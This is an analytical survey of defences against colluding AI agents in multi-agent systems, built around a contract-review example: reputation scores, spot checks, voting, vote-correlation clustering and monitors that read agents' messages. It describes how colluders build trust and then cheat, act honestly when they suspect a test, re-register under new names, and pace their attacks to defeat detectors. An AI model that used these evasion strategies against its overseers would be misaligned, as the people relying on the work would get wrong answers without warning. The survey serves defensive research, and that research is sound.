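A worker can behave honestly until its score is high and then use that score to get a wrong answer accepted. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which ten agents have to find the centre of a circle. Seven report the right point, and three with excellent records report a point with a sign error. The wrong answer wins if each of the three has more than 7/3 times the weight of an honest agent.

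To limit how much trust a worker can accumulate, Sarmenta suggests counting only its most recent checks. If f = 0.2 and the limit is 20 checks, no worker's credibility can exceed 0.99. With a threshold of 0.999, even the most trusted worker would then always need another worker to confirm its answer. He also suggests checking more often towards the end of a job, when a worker has less to lose.

Another approach is to make trust fall faster than it rises. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's trust as a/(a + b), where a is the accumulated evidence for the agent and b is the evidence against it. A safe action adds 1 to a, or more if the task is critical. An unsafe action adds a much larger amount to b. The system isolates an agent when its trust falls below a limit such as 0.3.

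Suppose an unsafe action counts ten times as much as a safe one. A worker with 20 safe actions would then be isolated after five unsafe ones, compared with 47 if both counted equally. But a worker that had first built up 200 safe actions could still take 46 unsafe ones without being isolated. With these numbers, a single unsafe action would isolate only a worker with at most four safe ones, although Li and colleagues say that a single confident detection can make trust collapse. The heavier penalty makes the attack take longer to prepare, but the orchestrator would still need to discount old evidence.

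In tests on teams of code-writing agents, some of which behaved well until a trigger appeared, DynaTrust's rate of successful defence exceeded 86%, an average improvement of 41.7% over an earlier system, AgentShield. The attacks consisted of harmful instructions and code, which an auditor can recognise from the text. A false notice period looks the same as a true one, so these results are little evidence of how quickly DynaTrust would detect a colluder in the contract pool.

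MiniRep, a third approach, re-examines each answer before weighting it by the agent's past record. It compares the answer with the others, has a small language model assess whether the answer is correct, and checks for suspicious behaviour such as an unexpected change between rounds of debate. On competition mathematics problems, it was right 61.95% of the time under attack, compared with 54.37% for the best of seven alternatives, which included established reputation systems. It beat all seven in 84 of 112 attack conditions. Results on other tasks were more mixed. A colluding majority would still have an advantage, because the assessment partly depends on agreement with other answers.

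None of these replies helps much when one cheat is valuable enough. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) compares what an agent can take now with the future earnings it would lose and the cost of building a new identity. If a worker expects to earn $100 from future contract reviews and someone offers it $5,000 to hide a clause, its reputation gives it no reason to refuse. The orchestrator therefore has to limit what it entrusts to a worker when a score is its only reason to trust that worker.

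### Mutual praise

When scores depend on reviews from other agents, members of a group can raise their scores by praising one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that registers many identities, which vouch for each other and build clean histories. An agent looking for a business partner then sees many seemingly independent recommendations and overlooks any genuine warning among them.

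Manipulating an agent's reputation is already cheap. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for public registries where AI agents can register and rate each other, has been running on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found widespread manipulation of reputations on all three blockchains it examined. Posting one fake review cost between $0.0027 and $0.055. According to measurements cited in *AgentValve* (2026), a single top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90.

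*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends accepting a review only from an agent that can prove it did business with the agent it is reviewing. It also proposes grouping reviewers whose money comes from the same source and limiting each group's influence. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes tying every agent to a verified person or organisation, so that a hundred recommendations from one owner's agents would not count as independent support.

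*AgentValve* limits the damage fake accounts can do without having to identify them. Each agent decides how much it will risk on the agents it knows, and trust can reach strangers only through these connections. If honest agents have extended a total of $100 of trust to a group, its members can't raise that limit by creating a thousand new identities or praising each other.

These measures work best when one owner controls all the identities, and are weaker against colluders with different owners who really do work together. The reviewers in the pair experiments were separate agents reviewing real work, and each approval improved the other's record. Proof that a transaction took place would not have exposed them, because only their claim to have checked the work was false.

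### Returning under a new name

An agent benefits from returning under a new name whenever newcomers start with a higher score than its own. In the system of Ebrahimi and colleagues, an agent whose score had fallen to 0.1 would return at 0.5. DynaTrust gives every new agent a trust score of 1.0, which would strongly encourage agents to return under new names if outsiders could register themselves.

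The standard defense against workers who return under new names is to make newcomers earn trust. Under Sarmenta's 1 − f/k rule, a returning worker starts again with zero passed checks, and the orchestrator will not rely on its answers alone. In simulations with f = 0.2 and a credibility threshold of 0.9999, the error rate stayed below 1 in 10,000 however often dishonest workers changed their names. They did the most damage when they kept one name until the orchestrator caught them.

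This protection also burdens honest newcomers, who have to pass the same checks. Sarmenta would let workers with verified identities start with more credibility and accumulate more of it. An entry fee or deposit could make new names expensive, but it would also keep out some honest workers.

### Copied agents and replaced models

Reputation scores rely on the worker staying the same over time. A home computer in a volunteer project changed little from week to week, but the owner of a language-model agent can replace its model overnight and keep its name. If the agent had passed twenty checks before the swap, those results would apply only to the old model. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists such model swapping among the threats to agent identity, alongside swarms of fake accounts.

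If the orchestrator knows about the change, it can reset the worker to its starting credibility and test it again, but this is slow. If one task in ten is a test, a worker needs about 200 assignments to pass 20 checks. In a review of 1,000 contracts shared among ten workers, each would pass only about 11 checks, which gives a credibility of 0.982 when f = 0.2. Scores therefore become most useful over several jobs, and a model that its maker updates between jobs may never pass enough checks before the next update. If the owner hides the change, only continued checks can reveal it.

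An agent's behaviour also depends on its memory. Cahyono describes a colluding agent as having learned the belief that a summary is enough evidence, which it carried over to new partners. An agent's record should therefore be tied to both its memory and its model. DynaTrust replaces an isolated agent with a replica that has the same role and abilities, an empty memory and full trust. This makes sense if the problem was in the memory, but if it was in the model, the replica starts with full trust despite having the same fault.

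Copying causes the opposite problem, because one agent can get many votes. Suppose five new workers, each with a credibility of 0.8, report "no such clause". Sarmenta's formula gives their answer a credibility of 0.999. If all five are copies of one model that overlooks annexes, the four extra answers add little evidence, so the credibility should be close to 0.8.

MiniRep limits the combined influence of all agents that run on the same model. The limit requires information about which model each agent uses, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a registry could supply it. But an owner who can secretly replace a model can also misreport it, and the limit doesn't address errors that models from different companies share.

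## Two-stage spot-checking: one proposed system examined

A worker that no spotter tested can still help a wrong answer win the vote. *A Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Colluding Attack Defense System* (Oikarinen and Xing, 2025) therefore proposes a second spot check after the vote. The system also uses credibility scores to choose workers, so it combines spot checks, voting and credibility scores, which most earlier designs used separately or in pairs.

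### One round

Every worker starts with a score of 5. The orchestrator has a fixed budget for each round. In the default simulation, the budget is 10 units, each worker uses 2, and each spotter uses 1. The orchestrator decides how many spotters to use and puts the rest of the budget toward workers, so two spotters leave enough for four workers. It needs at least one spotter and can't have more spotters than workers.

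It then draws the workers at random, in proportion to their scores. A worker whose score has risen to 8 is 1.6 times as likely to get a place as one that still has 5, and a worker with a score of zero never gets one.

Suppose the draw produces three colluders and one honest worker, and the contract's notice period is 60 days. Each of the two spotters gives one worker a contract with a known answer. One spotter tests a colluder, which fails, so its score drops to zero and it is permanently excluded. The other tests the honest worker, which passes. Untested workers may also vote, so the two remaining colluders answer 90 days and outvote the honest worker's 60.

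A spotter now checks one of the winners, chosen at random. The colluder fails the check, so the orchestrator sets both winners' scores to zero and counts the round as failed. If the colluder had passed, the round would have counted as a success, each winner would have gained 3 points, and the honest worker would have lost 2. A tie produces no answer and leaves the scores unchanged. When only two workers remain to vote, they must agree, and when only one remains, its answer stands.

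The orchestrator adds a spotter after a failed round and removes one after a successful round. With three spotters, a budget of 10 allows only three workers, so the spotters test every worker before the vote.

### The simulated results

Each run had 60 rounds, and the published figures are averages over 1,000 runs. The pool had 15 workers, five of them colluders in the default setting. The colluders agreed on the same wrong answer, while honest workers were right 99.99% of the time.

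Reliability is the share of rounds that succeed. The task success metric also takes account of how the workers voted. A successful round scores the winning side's share of the votes, and a failed round scores minus that share, so a three-to-one vote earns 0.75 if the answer is right and −0.75 if it is wrong. (The 2025 paper describes the numerator as the votes for the correct answer, but then a unanimous wrong vote would score zero. Its 2026 sequel counts the winning votes, which fits the published results.)

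| Colluders among 15 workers | Reliability, one stage | Reliability, two stages | Task success, one stage | Task success, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9953 | 0.9955 |
| 5 | 0.9900 | 0.9904 | 0.9678 | 0.9691 |
| 8 | 0.9734 | 0.9765 | 0.9418 | 0.9472 |
| 11 | 0.9563 | 0.9626 | 0.9220 | 0.9330 |
| 14 | 0.8876 | 0.9360 | 0.8683 | 0.9177 |
| 15 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.0167 | −0.0167 |

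Oikarinen and Xing explain that the system works with 14 colluders and a single honest worker because the checks remove nearly all the colluders in the first few rounds, after which the honest worker answers alone. The system's high reliability therefore depends on the job being long. With two stages, about 3.8 of the 60 rounds failed. The same number of failures would mean a reliability of 62% in a job of ten rounds, and 99.6% in a review of 1,000 contracts.

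With 15 colluders the system fails, probably because the checks removed the colluders as usual and left nobody to do the work. The paper describes this as the point where malicious agents completely dominate, but if they had won every round, the metric would be −1. It was −1/60, which is what one unanimous wrong vote would produce if the other 59 rounds had no result. For the company, unfinished work is much better than 1,000 wrong notice periods.

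### How much the second check adds

Oikarinen and Xing conclude that two stages consistently outperform one. Their results support this when the number of colluders varies, since two stages had higher task success for every number from 1 to 14. But with five colluders, the improvement is one more successful round in 2,500.

The difference in task success between one and two stages is too small to distinguish from chance. Each of the paper's six tables includes a result for the default settings, so we can see how much results vary when the settings stay the same. Task success ranged from 0.9659 to 0.9681 with one stage, averaging 0.9675, and from 0.9657 to 0.9691 with two, averaging 0.9678. The paper's text gives 0.9870 for the same settings, which matches none of the tables, and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

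The claim fails when the budget varies. Across the 12 budgets from 4 to 15, one stage had higher task success at six, two stages did at five, and they tied at one. The paper says that a single check mostly does better above a budget of 6, but its conclusion doesn't mention this. By the paper's formula, budgets of 3 and 4 units both allow one spotter and one worker, yet task success is zero at 3 and about 0.35 at 4, so the simulation must follow some rule that the paper doesn't state.

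The second check adds so little in the default setting because few wrong answers get past the first. If the orchestrator starts with two spotters and four workers, five colluders get a wrong answer through the vote in only 4% of first rounds, and less often as the spotters remove them. The second check helps more with 14 colluders, when a wrong answer wins 87% of first rounds. It also helps more when spotters are expensive. When a spotter cost 3 units and a worker 1, the second check raised task success from 0.9284 to 0.9427.

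With 14 colluders, part of the gain may come from keeping the one honest worker in the pool. The paper doesn't specify how its one-stage version adjusts scores after a wrong answer wins. If the honest worker lost 2 points each time, three defeats would remove it from the pool, and every later round would fail.

Raising the penalty for a losing vote improved task success more than adding the second check did. With two stages, increasing the penalty from 2 points to 5 raised task success from 0.9657 to 0.9791, because a colluder that started with 5 points was then eliminated after one defeat. An honest worker could also be eliminated after one mistake.

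Neither measure captures what may be the main benefit of checking after the vote, which is catching wrong answers before they are accepted. A round counts as failed whether the orchestrator catches the wrong answer or accepts it. In the contract review, the orchestrator can reassign a contract if it catches the mistake, but an undetected mistake ends up in the final report. With a perfect spotter, the second check would stop every wrong answer. The rate of accepted wrong answers would show this benefit, but the paper reports only how often rounds succeed.

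### What the second check needs to know

Everyone on the winning side gave the same answer, so a spotter that checks any one member's answer to the real contract is checking the answer the orchestrator is about to accept. To do this, the spotter must be able to recognise the correct answer to a task that the orchestrator handed out because it didn't know the answer. Oikarinen and Xing assume that spotters are perfect.

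With such a spotter, the vote is hardly necessary. The orchestrator could ask one worker, have the spotter check the answer, and move on to another worker if the answer is wrong. With five colluders among 15 workers, it would need to ask 1.45 workers on average to get a correct answer. At 3 units per attempt, that comes to 4.4 units instead of 10.

The second check could instead be another contract with a known answer, like the first. The paper's wording allows both readings because it describes the spotter as checking the worker for collusion in order to validate the output. The difference hardly matters in the simulation, because a colluder that always cheats fails either kind of check.

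In both cases, the budget formula covers the workers and the spotters used before the vote, but not the second check, which tests the winner afterwards. Two spotters and four workers already use all 10 units, so if the second check used 1 unit, the orchestrator would have to give up one of the first tests. The chance that the first round fails would then rise from 13% to 24%. Redoing the contract could use even more of the budget, since Staab points out that recomputing a result takes as many resources as producing it. A fair comparison would give both versions the same total budget, and the one-stage version might well do better.

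In *A Q-Learning Based Multi-Agent Mechanism for Collusion Tolerance in Voting-Based Systems*, Oikarinen and Xing (2026) acknowledge that the 2025 system adapts slowly to heavy collusion and keeps spending its whole budget after most colluders have gone. The new version learns by trial and error how many spotters and workers to use. With 50 colluders among 150 workers, it raised task success from 0.8571 to 0.8890, but reliability fell from 0.9962 to 0.9348, which means about 17 times as many failed rounds. The comparison of task success favours the new version because the metric now includes a bonus for unspent money, so a system that always spends its full budget can't score above 0.87, even if every vote is unanimous and correct.

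### Cleverer colluders and new names

Neither paper tested colluders that adapt to the defence. The first check by itself would not expose conditional colluders, because a spotter tests each of them alone. In a vote of four, they would cheat only when they held at least three places, which happens in about one draw in 13 when five of the 15 workers collude.

Here the second check could be much more useful than it was in the simulation. If the spotter checked the answer to the real contract, it would catch the whole winning group the first time they cheated. At most two of the five colluders would remain, too few to win another vote of four. But if the spotter gave one of the winners another contract with a known answer, the colluder would answer correctly, and the orchestrator would reward the entire group.

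A worker that recognises the first check as a test could avoid it in the same way. *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control robots, offers some evidence that suspecting a test affects behaviour. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was unsafe in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning showed it suspected an evaluation, compared with 39% of the others. However, the paper found no systematic effect on outcomes, and in one case a model suspected a test but still took the hazardous action.

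The results also depend on exclusion being permanent. If caught colluders could return under new names, drawing workers by score would give some protection. If ten honest workers each had a score of 20, five colluders returning with the starting score of 5 would have only 11% of the total points, and so about 11% of the places. But a hundred new identities would have 71%. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) notes that creating another agent identity costs almost nothing, and recommends limiting how fast identities can be created and charging their operators to register.

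### Imperfect spotters and language-model workers

A spotter's mistakes would do more damage after the vote than before it, because one failed check removes everyone on the winning side. Once the colluders have gone, each wrong rejection of a correct answer at the second check would remove up to four honest workers, so three mistakes could empty a pool of ten. If the check made one such mistake every 50 contracts, that would take about 150 contracts on average.

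The spotter could also make the opposite mistake and approve a wrong answer. If this happened in the first round, the winning colluders would rise to 8 points and an outvoted honest worker would fall to 3, so each colluder would be 2.7 times as likely as the honest worker to get a place in the next draw. In their sequel, Oikarinen and Xing recognise that both kinds of error would generally make the results worse, but they leave studying these errors to future work.

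A language model would be a very imperfect spotter. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) tested how well language-model judges recognise collusion in a committee. The score was the probability that a judge rates a colluding case as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would give 0.5. The judges scored 0.97 after the vote but only 0.67 before it. Even the higher score is little evidence of skill, because a simple rule that flagged any vote for the colluders' chosen option scored 0.99. In the contract review, a judge without the true notice period couldn't use this shortcut, because it couldn't tell which answer the colluders had chosen.

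Honest language-model workers would also be wrong much more often than one time in 10,000. When Oikarinen and Xing lowered honest workers' accuracy to 90%, reliability was 0.9675 with two stages and 0.9668 with one. At 50% accuracy, it was 0.21 with two stages, slightly lower than with one. Xing and Lin (2025) note in *Looking Forward* that AI agents can give different outputs when they repeat the same task, so removing a worker after a single failed check is too harsh here as well.

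Shared mistakes would do even more damage. If three of four workers overlooked the same annex, a perfect spotter would catch the mistake, but the orchestrator would remove all three as colluders. A spotter that also overlooked the annex would approve their answer, and the worker that found the clause would lose points.

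## Finding colluders from who votes with whom

Spot checks need someone who knows the right answer. When no one does, the orchestrator can still use the record of past votes. Whenever colluders outvote honest workers, the two groups vote against each other, and over many votes this forms a pattern. Staab and Engel (2009), in *Collusion Detection for Grid Computing*, use this pattern to find colluders without knowing the right answer to any task.

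### Counting sides

For every pair of workers, the orchestrator counts the shared votes in which they were on the same side (c1) and on opposite sides (c2). One side is the majority, meaning the largest group that gave the same answer. Everyone else is in the minority, even if their answers differ. The orchestrator then estimates the pair's correlation, the probability that the two end up on the same side when they share a vote, as

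(c1 + 1)/(c1 + c2 + 2).

The added 1 and 2 pull the estimate toward 0.5 when a pair has few shared votes. A pair with no shared votes gets 0.5, and a pair that agreed in its only shared vote gets 0.67 instead of 1. Unlike the error correlation r used earlier, this estimate also counts agreement on right answers.

Suppose six workers take part in 100 votes, with three workers in each, so each pair shares about 20 votes. Workers 1 to 4 are honest, and workers 5 and 6 collude.

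| Pair | Same side | Opposite sides | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of workers 1 to 4 | 18 | 2 | 0.86 |
| Workers 5 and 6 | 18 | 2 | 0.86 |
| One of workers 1 to 4 with worker 5 or 6 | 6 | 14 | 0.32 |

The orchestrator draws a graph with a point for each worker and a line between each pair, weighted by their estimated correlation. A clustering algorithm then removes weak lines until only tightly connected groups remain. Here it would remove the eight lines with a weight of 0.32, leaving workers 1 to 4 in one cluster and workers 5 and 6 in another. The method assumes that more than half of the workers are honest, so the orchestrator trusts the largest cluster and suspects everyone else.

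Colluders have few ways around this. Splitting into several groups or voting against each other doesn't help, because they still fall outside the largest cluster. They also can't make two honest workers disagree, since both give the right answer whether or not it wins the vote. A colluder can look honest only if it stops colluding and votes with the honest workers.

### Why frequent cheats are easier to find

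The contract pool has three colluders among ten workers, and the honest workers always read correctly. Honest workers therefore always vote with each other, while unconditional colluders vote with each other and never with an honest worker. A handful of shared votes is enough to separate the two groups.

A conditional colluder votes with an honest worker unless the third voter is also a colluder. The third voter is a colluder in two cases out of eight, so the correlation between a conditional colluder and an honest worker is 0.75. A review of 1,000 contracts gives each pair about 67 shared votes. The estimated correlations would then be about 0.99 for two honest workers and 0.74 for a colluder and an honest worker. The difference is smaller than with unconditional colluders but still clear.

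In a large pool, the third voter is a colluder with probability f, so the correlation between a conditional colluder and an honest worker is 1 − f.

| Fraction of colluders f | Votes the colluders win | Correlation with honest workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.1% | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 2.8% | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 21.6% | 0.70 |

Colluders that are hard to detect therefore rarely win. Staab and Engel conclude that a group can't sabotage the work effectively if correlation fails to expose it. This is true when sabotage is measured by the average error rate, but not when a group cheats only on the most important supplier's contract, because a single vote leaves no pattern to detect.

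### How many votes it takes

Staab and Engel tested two clustering algorithms in a simulation of 100 workers, 10% of them malicious, with three workers per vote. Honest workers made a mistake on 0.22% of tasks. Each result is an average over 1,000 randomly generated voting records.

The better algorithm, Markov clustering, simulates random walks that tend to follow strong lines and so stay within tightly connected groups. With suitable settings, it found every unconditional colluder and flagged no honest workers (an F1 of 1) once pairs had shared an average of four votes. Above ten shared votes, nearly any setting worked.

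Detecting conditional colluders took about 60 shared votes per pair. With only ten colluders among 100 workers, a colluder and an honest worker vote differently in about 9% of their shared votes, so after four shared votes 68% of such pairs have never disagreed. Staab and Engel also had to exaggerate the differences between correlations by raising each one to the 20th power, which turns 0.98 and 0.90 into 0.67 and 0.12. Without this step, the algorithm found no conditional colluders.

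The risk of false accusations depended on the algorithm and its settings. Markov clustering flagged many honest workers as colluders in one narrow range of settings. The other algorithm, minimum-cut tree clustering, made no false accusations in the tests with unconditional colluders, partly because it classifies everyone as honest when it can't find a suitable split. But it needed at least eight shared votes per pair, and it found no conditional colluders even with 200.

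For each pair among 100 workers to share 60 votes, the orchestrator needs to hold 99,000 votes, with each worker taking part in nearly 3,000. Ten workers need only 900 votes in total. The method therefore suits a small team that works together for a long time much better than a large pool of strangers.

### Starting from disagreements

Araujo, Farinha and colleagues (2011), in *A Maximum Independent Set Approach for Collusion Detection in Voting Pools*, point out that in a very large system two workers may rarely share more than two tasks. Their method draws a line between two workers if they have ever given different answers to the same task. Honest workers who never make mistakes never disagree, so they form an independent set, meaning a group in which no two members are joined by a line. The method looks for the largest independent set and treats its members as honest and everyone else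 as suspect.

This method can still accuse honest workers, but the number is limited. Suppose there are h honest workers and b colluders, with h at least as large as b. The honest workers form an independent set, so the largest independent set has at least h members. At most b of its members can be colluders, which leaves at least h − b honest ones. The method therefore accuses at most b honest workers, or three of the seven in the contract pool.

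Colluders who keep cheating can't all stay in the trusted set, because they don't choose which honest workers they outvote. With 200 colluders and 800 honest workers, after 231 votes against honest workers the colluders will probably have opposed more than 200 different ones. The largest independent set can then no longer contain all the colluders.

Finding the largest set exactly takes far too long in a big pool, so Araujo and colleagues use approximations. One starts with the worker that has disagreed with the most others and removes workers whose count is above average. This can expose even conditional colluders, who never lose a vote. Every disagreement between a colluder and an honest worker adds one vote against each of them, and because there are fewer colluders, each receives more votes against it on average. In the contract pool, a conditional colluder averages 0.39 votes against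 it per task, compared with 0.17 for an honest worker.

An earlier method, from *Defeating Colluding Nodes in Desktop Grid Computing Platforms* (Silaghi, Araujo and colleagues, 2009), counts the votes against each worker. It uses the counts to identify workers who cheat independently, then requests two more answers for any task where an apparently honest worker was outvoted. It needs at least three voters per task, because with only two, both could be colluders and no one would disagree.

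Araujo and colleagues tested their approximations on up to 30,000 workers, each taking part in about 30 three-worker votes. A fifth of the workers were conditional colluders, and another fifth cheated independently on 30% of tasks. The orchestrator accepted wrong answers in 0.13% to 0.23% of votes, compared with about 10% if it had accepted every majority answer. It also discarded right answers in 3% to 6% of votes. The most accurate approximation took 15 minutes with 30,000 workers, and the fastest took less than six seconds.

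These results required far less evidence than clustering needs. In a pool of 1,000 workers with 30 votes each, the average pair shares only 0.06 votes.

Colluders who know the method can defeat it by keeping track of past attacks. Two of them outvote an honest worker together only if no chain of earlier joint attacks connects them. Every algorithm that Araujo and colleagues tried was nearly useless against this strategy, but the strategy severely limits how often colluders can cheat. In the contract pool, the three colluders could win only two votes against an honest worker. They could also cheat on the eight or so contracts in 1,000 where all three voters were colluders, because a unanimous vote contains no disagreement to detect. That makes about ten wrong answers in total, compared with 183 for ordinary conditional colluders.

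An easier way for colluders to escape detection is to change identities. When they took a new identity after every attack, most of the algorithms did badly. The exception divided each worker's disagreements by the number of votes it had taken part in, so a newcomer that cheated right away stood out.

### Updating the groups as answers arrive

*A Dynamic Approach for Characterizing Collusion in Desktop Grids* (Canon, Jeannot and Weissman, 2010) presents a method that re-estimates which workers belong together each time a worker returns an answer. Each worker starts as a group of one. Two groups merge once they have answered enough of the same tasks without disagreeing, and workers leave a group if they disagree with another member.

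The method doesn't count an answer that only one worker gives as a disagreement, because it may be an individual mistake. A disagreement therefore needs at least two workers on each side, so a vote of three could never produce one. In most of the simulations, the orchestrator asked four workers about each task, then up to six more if no three gave the same answer.

The orchestrator also estimates how often each group agrees with the largest group, which it assumes is honest. A group that agrees with the largest one 80% of the time can collude on at most 20% of tasks. Another version estimates collusion directly, but needs a separate way to decide which answer is right. Both versions assume that at least half of the workers are honest, that each worker's behaviour stays the same, and that two workers never give the same wrong answer unless they collude.

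In a typical simulation, 20 of 100 workers colluded on half of their tasks. The version based on agreement formed groups of 79, 20 and 1, which separated all the colluders but put one honest worker in a group of its own. It also estimated that the colluders agreed with the honest group 80% of the time, rather than the true 50%, because when a colluder had no partner in a vote, the orchestrator treated its wrong answer as an individual fault and ignored it.

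Small groups that cheated occasionally were the hardest to identify. When 2% of workers colluded on half of their tasks, neither version reached a reliable estimate. When a group colluded on 1% of tasks, the estimate quickly settled at zero, which is close to the true rate but misses the collusion.

A follow-up by Canon, Jeannot and Weissman, *A Scheduling and Certification Algorithm for Defeating Collusion in Desktop Grids*, uses these groups to decide which answers to accept. Fewer than 1% of accepted answers were wrong in 97% of the simulations, while up to 30% were wrong under SETI@home's voting rule. The system also gives each task to one worker at a time, so a colluder must decide whether to cheat before it knows whether a partner will get the same task. This makes conditional collusion much riskier. This precaution would be easy to add to the contract pool, though each contract would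 take longer.

### When honest workers share a model

When these methods are applied to language models, their weakest point is the assumption that honest agents make different mistakes. Staab and Engel considered this reasonable for grid computing, and it mostly was. But different language models often make the same mistake, as *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found for legal questions, and copies of a single model have even more in common.

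Suppose all ten workers in the contract pool are honest, with six running on model A and four on model B. Model A always misses annexes, and one contract in five has its termination clause in an annex. On those contracts, the six answer "no such clause" and the four give the right notice period. After 67 shared votes, the estimated correlation is 0.99 between workers on the same model and 0.79 between workers on different models. With conditional colluders, the figures were 0.99 and 0.74, so an algorithm sensitive enough to find the colluders would probably split this pool as well. It would then classify the six workers on model A as honest, because they are the largest cluster, and flag the four that read every contract correctly as colluders.

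If all ten workers ran on model A, they would never disagree, so the method would find nobody to suspect.

Clustering tolerates independent mistakes much better than the independent-set method, which treats a single disagreement as evidence. If every worker misreads one contract in ten at random, the correlation between two honest workers falls to 0.84, and between a conditional colluder and an honest worker to 0.63. That gap is still wide enough to detect. At the same error rate, two honest workers would disagree about 13 times in 67 shared votes. The independent-set method would then draw a line between nearly every pair, and the largest independent set might contain only one worker.

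### Correcting for similarity

A fairer test would check whether two workers make the same mistakes more often than expected of similar honest workers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) takes the questions that two models both got wrong and counts how often they chose the same wrong option. It then shuffles the wrong answers among those questions many times to see how many matches each model's habits would produce by chance.

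Suppose two workers are both wrong about 20 contracts, and each answers "no such clause" for 15 of them. If their answers were otherwise unrelated, they would both say "no such clause" about 11 times, so 12 such matches would be no evidence of collusion.

The test needs many questions that both models get wrong. The paper compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 questions, and one comparison had only 12 such questions, too few for a statistically significant result. On one question, all four models in the study gave the same answer, which differed from the answer key. If the key was wrong, an orchestrator that relied on it would mistake four correct answers for collusion.

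*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also allows for questions with an especially tempting wrong answer. It takes the cases where at least one of two models is wrong and measures how often both give the same wrong answer. If the models are wrong at rates p₁ and p₂, the share expected by chance is

p₁p₂/(p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂) × h,

where h is the probability that two wrong answers from the other models match. The final score is the observed share minus the expected share, divided by 1 minus the expected share. If two workers are each wrong 10% of the time and h is 0.8, chance would produce a match in 4% of these cases. An observed share of 40% would give a score of 0.37.

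Even this score would not distinguish colluders from copies, because the formula assumes that the two models fail independently. Workers that overlook the same annexes would score highly without coordinating. The paper uses the score to study shared failures, for which a high score for similar models is the right result.

To detect collusion, the orchestrator needs a baseline for how often the same models make matching mistakes when they can't coordinate. It could run fresh copies of them separately on contracts with known answers, then look for pairs that match much more often in real votes. A general allowance for models from the same company can't replace this baseline, because Kim and colleagues found that, among 71 models, sharing a company raised the rate of matching errors by only 2.2 percentage points after adjusting for accuracy. If a worker's owner conceals which model the worker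 uses, the orchestrator can't measure the baseline.

Errors in the analysis can also look like discoveries. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a statistical study of a real incident, reports that every unexplained zero in its results was a bug, and that tracing each one changed the result.

### Discounting votes and checking suspects

The orchestrator can decide whether to accept an answer without knowing why workers agree. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) puts faulty and hostile agents in one category because the other agents can't tell them apart. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) combines yes-or-no judgements from several models while estimating how strongly each pair tends to agree beyond what the right answer explains. With this method, if two workers nearly always vote together, the second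 vote adds little, whether they are copies or colluders. This is safer than using voting records to accuse workers, because a mistaken estimate only changes the weight of a vote, while a mistaken accusation could remove an honest worker from the pool.

In some systems, similar answers are even a sign of honesty. *Trust, but verify* (Yuan, Snewin and colleagues, 2025) describes a network whose members must run a designated model on their own computers. Most members are honest, so a computer whose answers differ from the rest is probably running the wrong model. Comparing answers in this way could help the contract company notice that an owner had secretly replaced a worker's model. But a match would show only that the worker uses the expected model, and its answers could still be wrong.

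Voting like other workers is not enough evidence to exclude a worker for collusion. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) defines collusion as coordination that involves direct or indirect communication and harms agents outside the group, and a voting record shows neither.

The orchestrator can have a trusted reader check some of the contracts on which the clusters disagreed. This shows which cluster was wrong, so the orchestrator no longer has to assume that the largest one is honest. It can then give the same contracts to fresh copies of the suspects' models, with empty memories and no contact with other workers. If the copies repeat the mistakes, the likely cause is a shared blind spot. If they read the contracts correctly, collusion becomes more likely, although the original workers may instead have been misled by a shared prompt or something in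 their memories.

Tests of such a detector should include honest groups that resemble colluders. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* does this for monitors that read agents' messages and internal activity, using groups that coordinate honestly in private or openly state a preference. For a detector based on votes, the equivalent test is a pool of honest workers, several of which run on the same model.

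## Finding collusion in actions, messages and model activations

Voting records expose colluders only after many shared votes, and they don't show whether two workers ever coordinated. An orchestrator can look for more direct evidence in agents' actions, their messages to each other, and their models' activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

### Comparing actions with the best joint outcome

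In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents cooperative tasks whose best possible joint result could be calculated. In one task, modelled on the work-tracking software Jira, agents share out software jobs according to their skills and available hours. They talk for several rounds, then each picks a job. The team earns points for every job it takes on, more for urgent ones, and loses points when a job suits its agent badly or two agents pick the same one. Regret is the number of points by which the team falls short of its best possible result.

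Suppose three workers each claim one of three batches of contracts, for these points:

| Worker | Batch A | Batch B | Batch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

If two workers claim the same batch, the team loses 10 points, but the workers' own points don't change. The team earns the most, 21 points, when worker 1 takes C, worker 2 takes B and worker 3 takes A. Workers 1 and 2 collude to keep the batches they like best, so worker 1 takes A and they persuade worker 3 to take C. The team then earns 8 + 8 + 1 = 17 points, a regret of 4.

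Poor coordination could produce the same regret, so Nakamura and colleagues also calculate who benefits. An agent's own regret is the number of extra points it could have earned by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. Here it is 0 for both colluders and 7 − 1 = 6 for worker 3. The coalition advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the suspected group's average regret, which is 6 here. In the best outcome it would have been −1, because worker 1 gives up 2 points by taking C.

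A team's overall result can look normal even when some of its agents collude. In a hospital task, Nakamura and colleagues told some agents to maximise their own group's reward while keeping the overall result normal. When the group included the agent that distributes shared supplies, overall regret was about as low as in honest runs, but the group usually had an advantage over the other agents.

### When words and actions differ

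The researchers tested whether agents would collude without instructions by giving two agents in each team a private channel, described neutrally, and comparing these teams with teams that had no such channel. In other runs, they also told the two agents to maximise their joint reward. GPT-5.4 judged the messages, rating the signs of collusion from 0 to 5.

| Number of models, out of 19 | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
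|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 | 15 |
| Judge's rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 | 15 |

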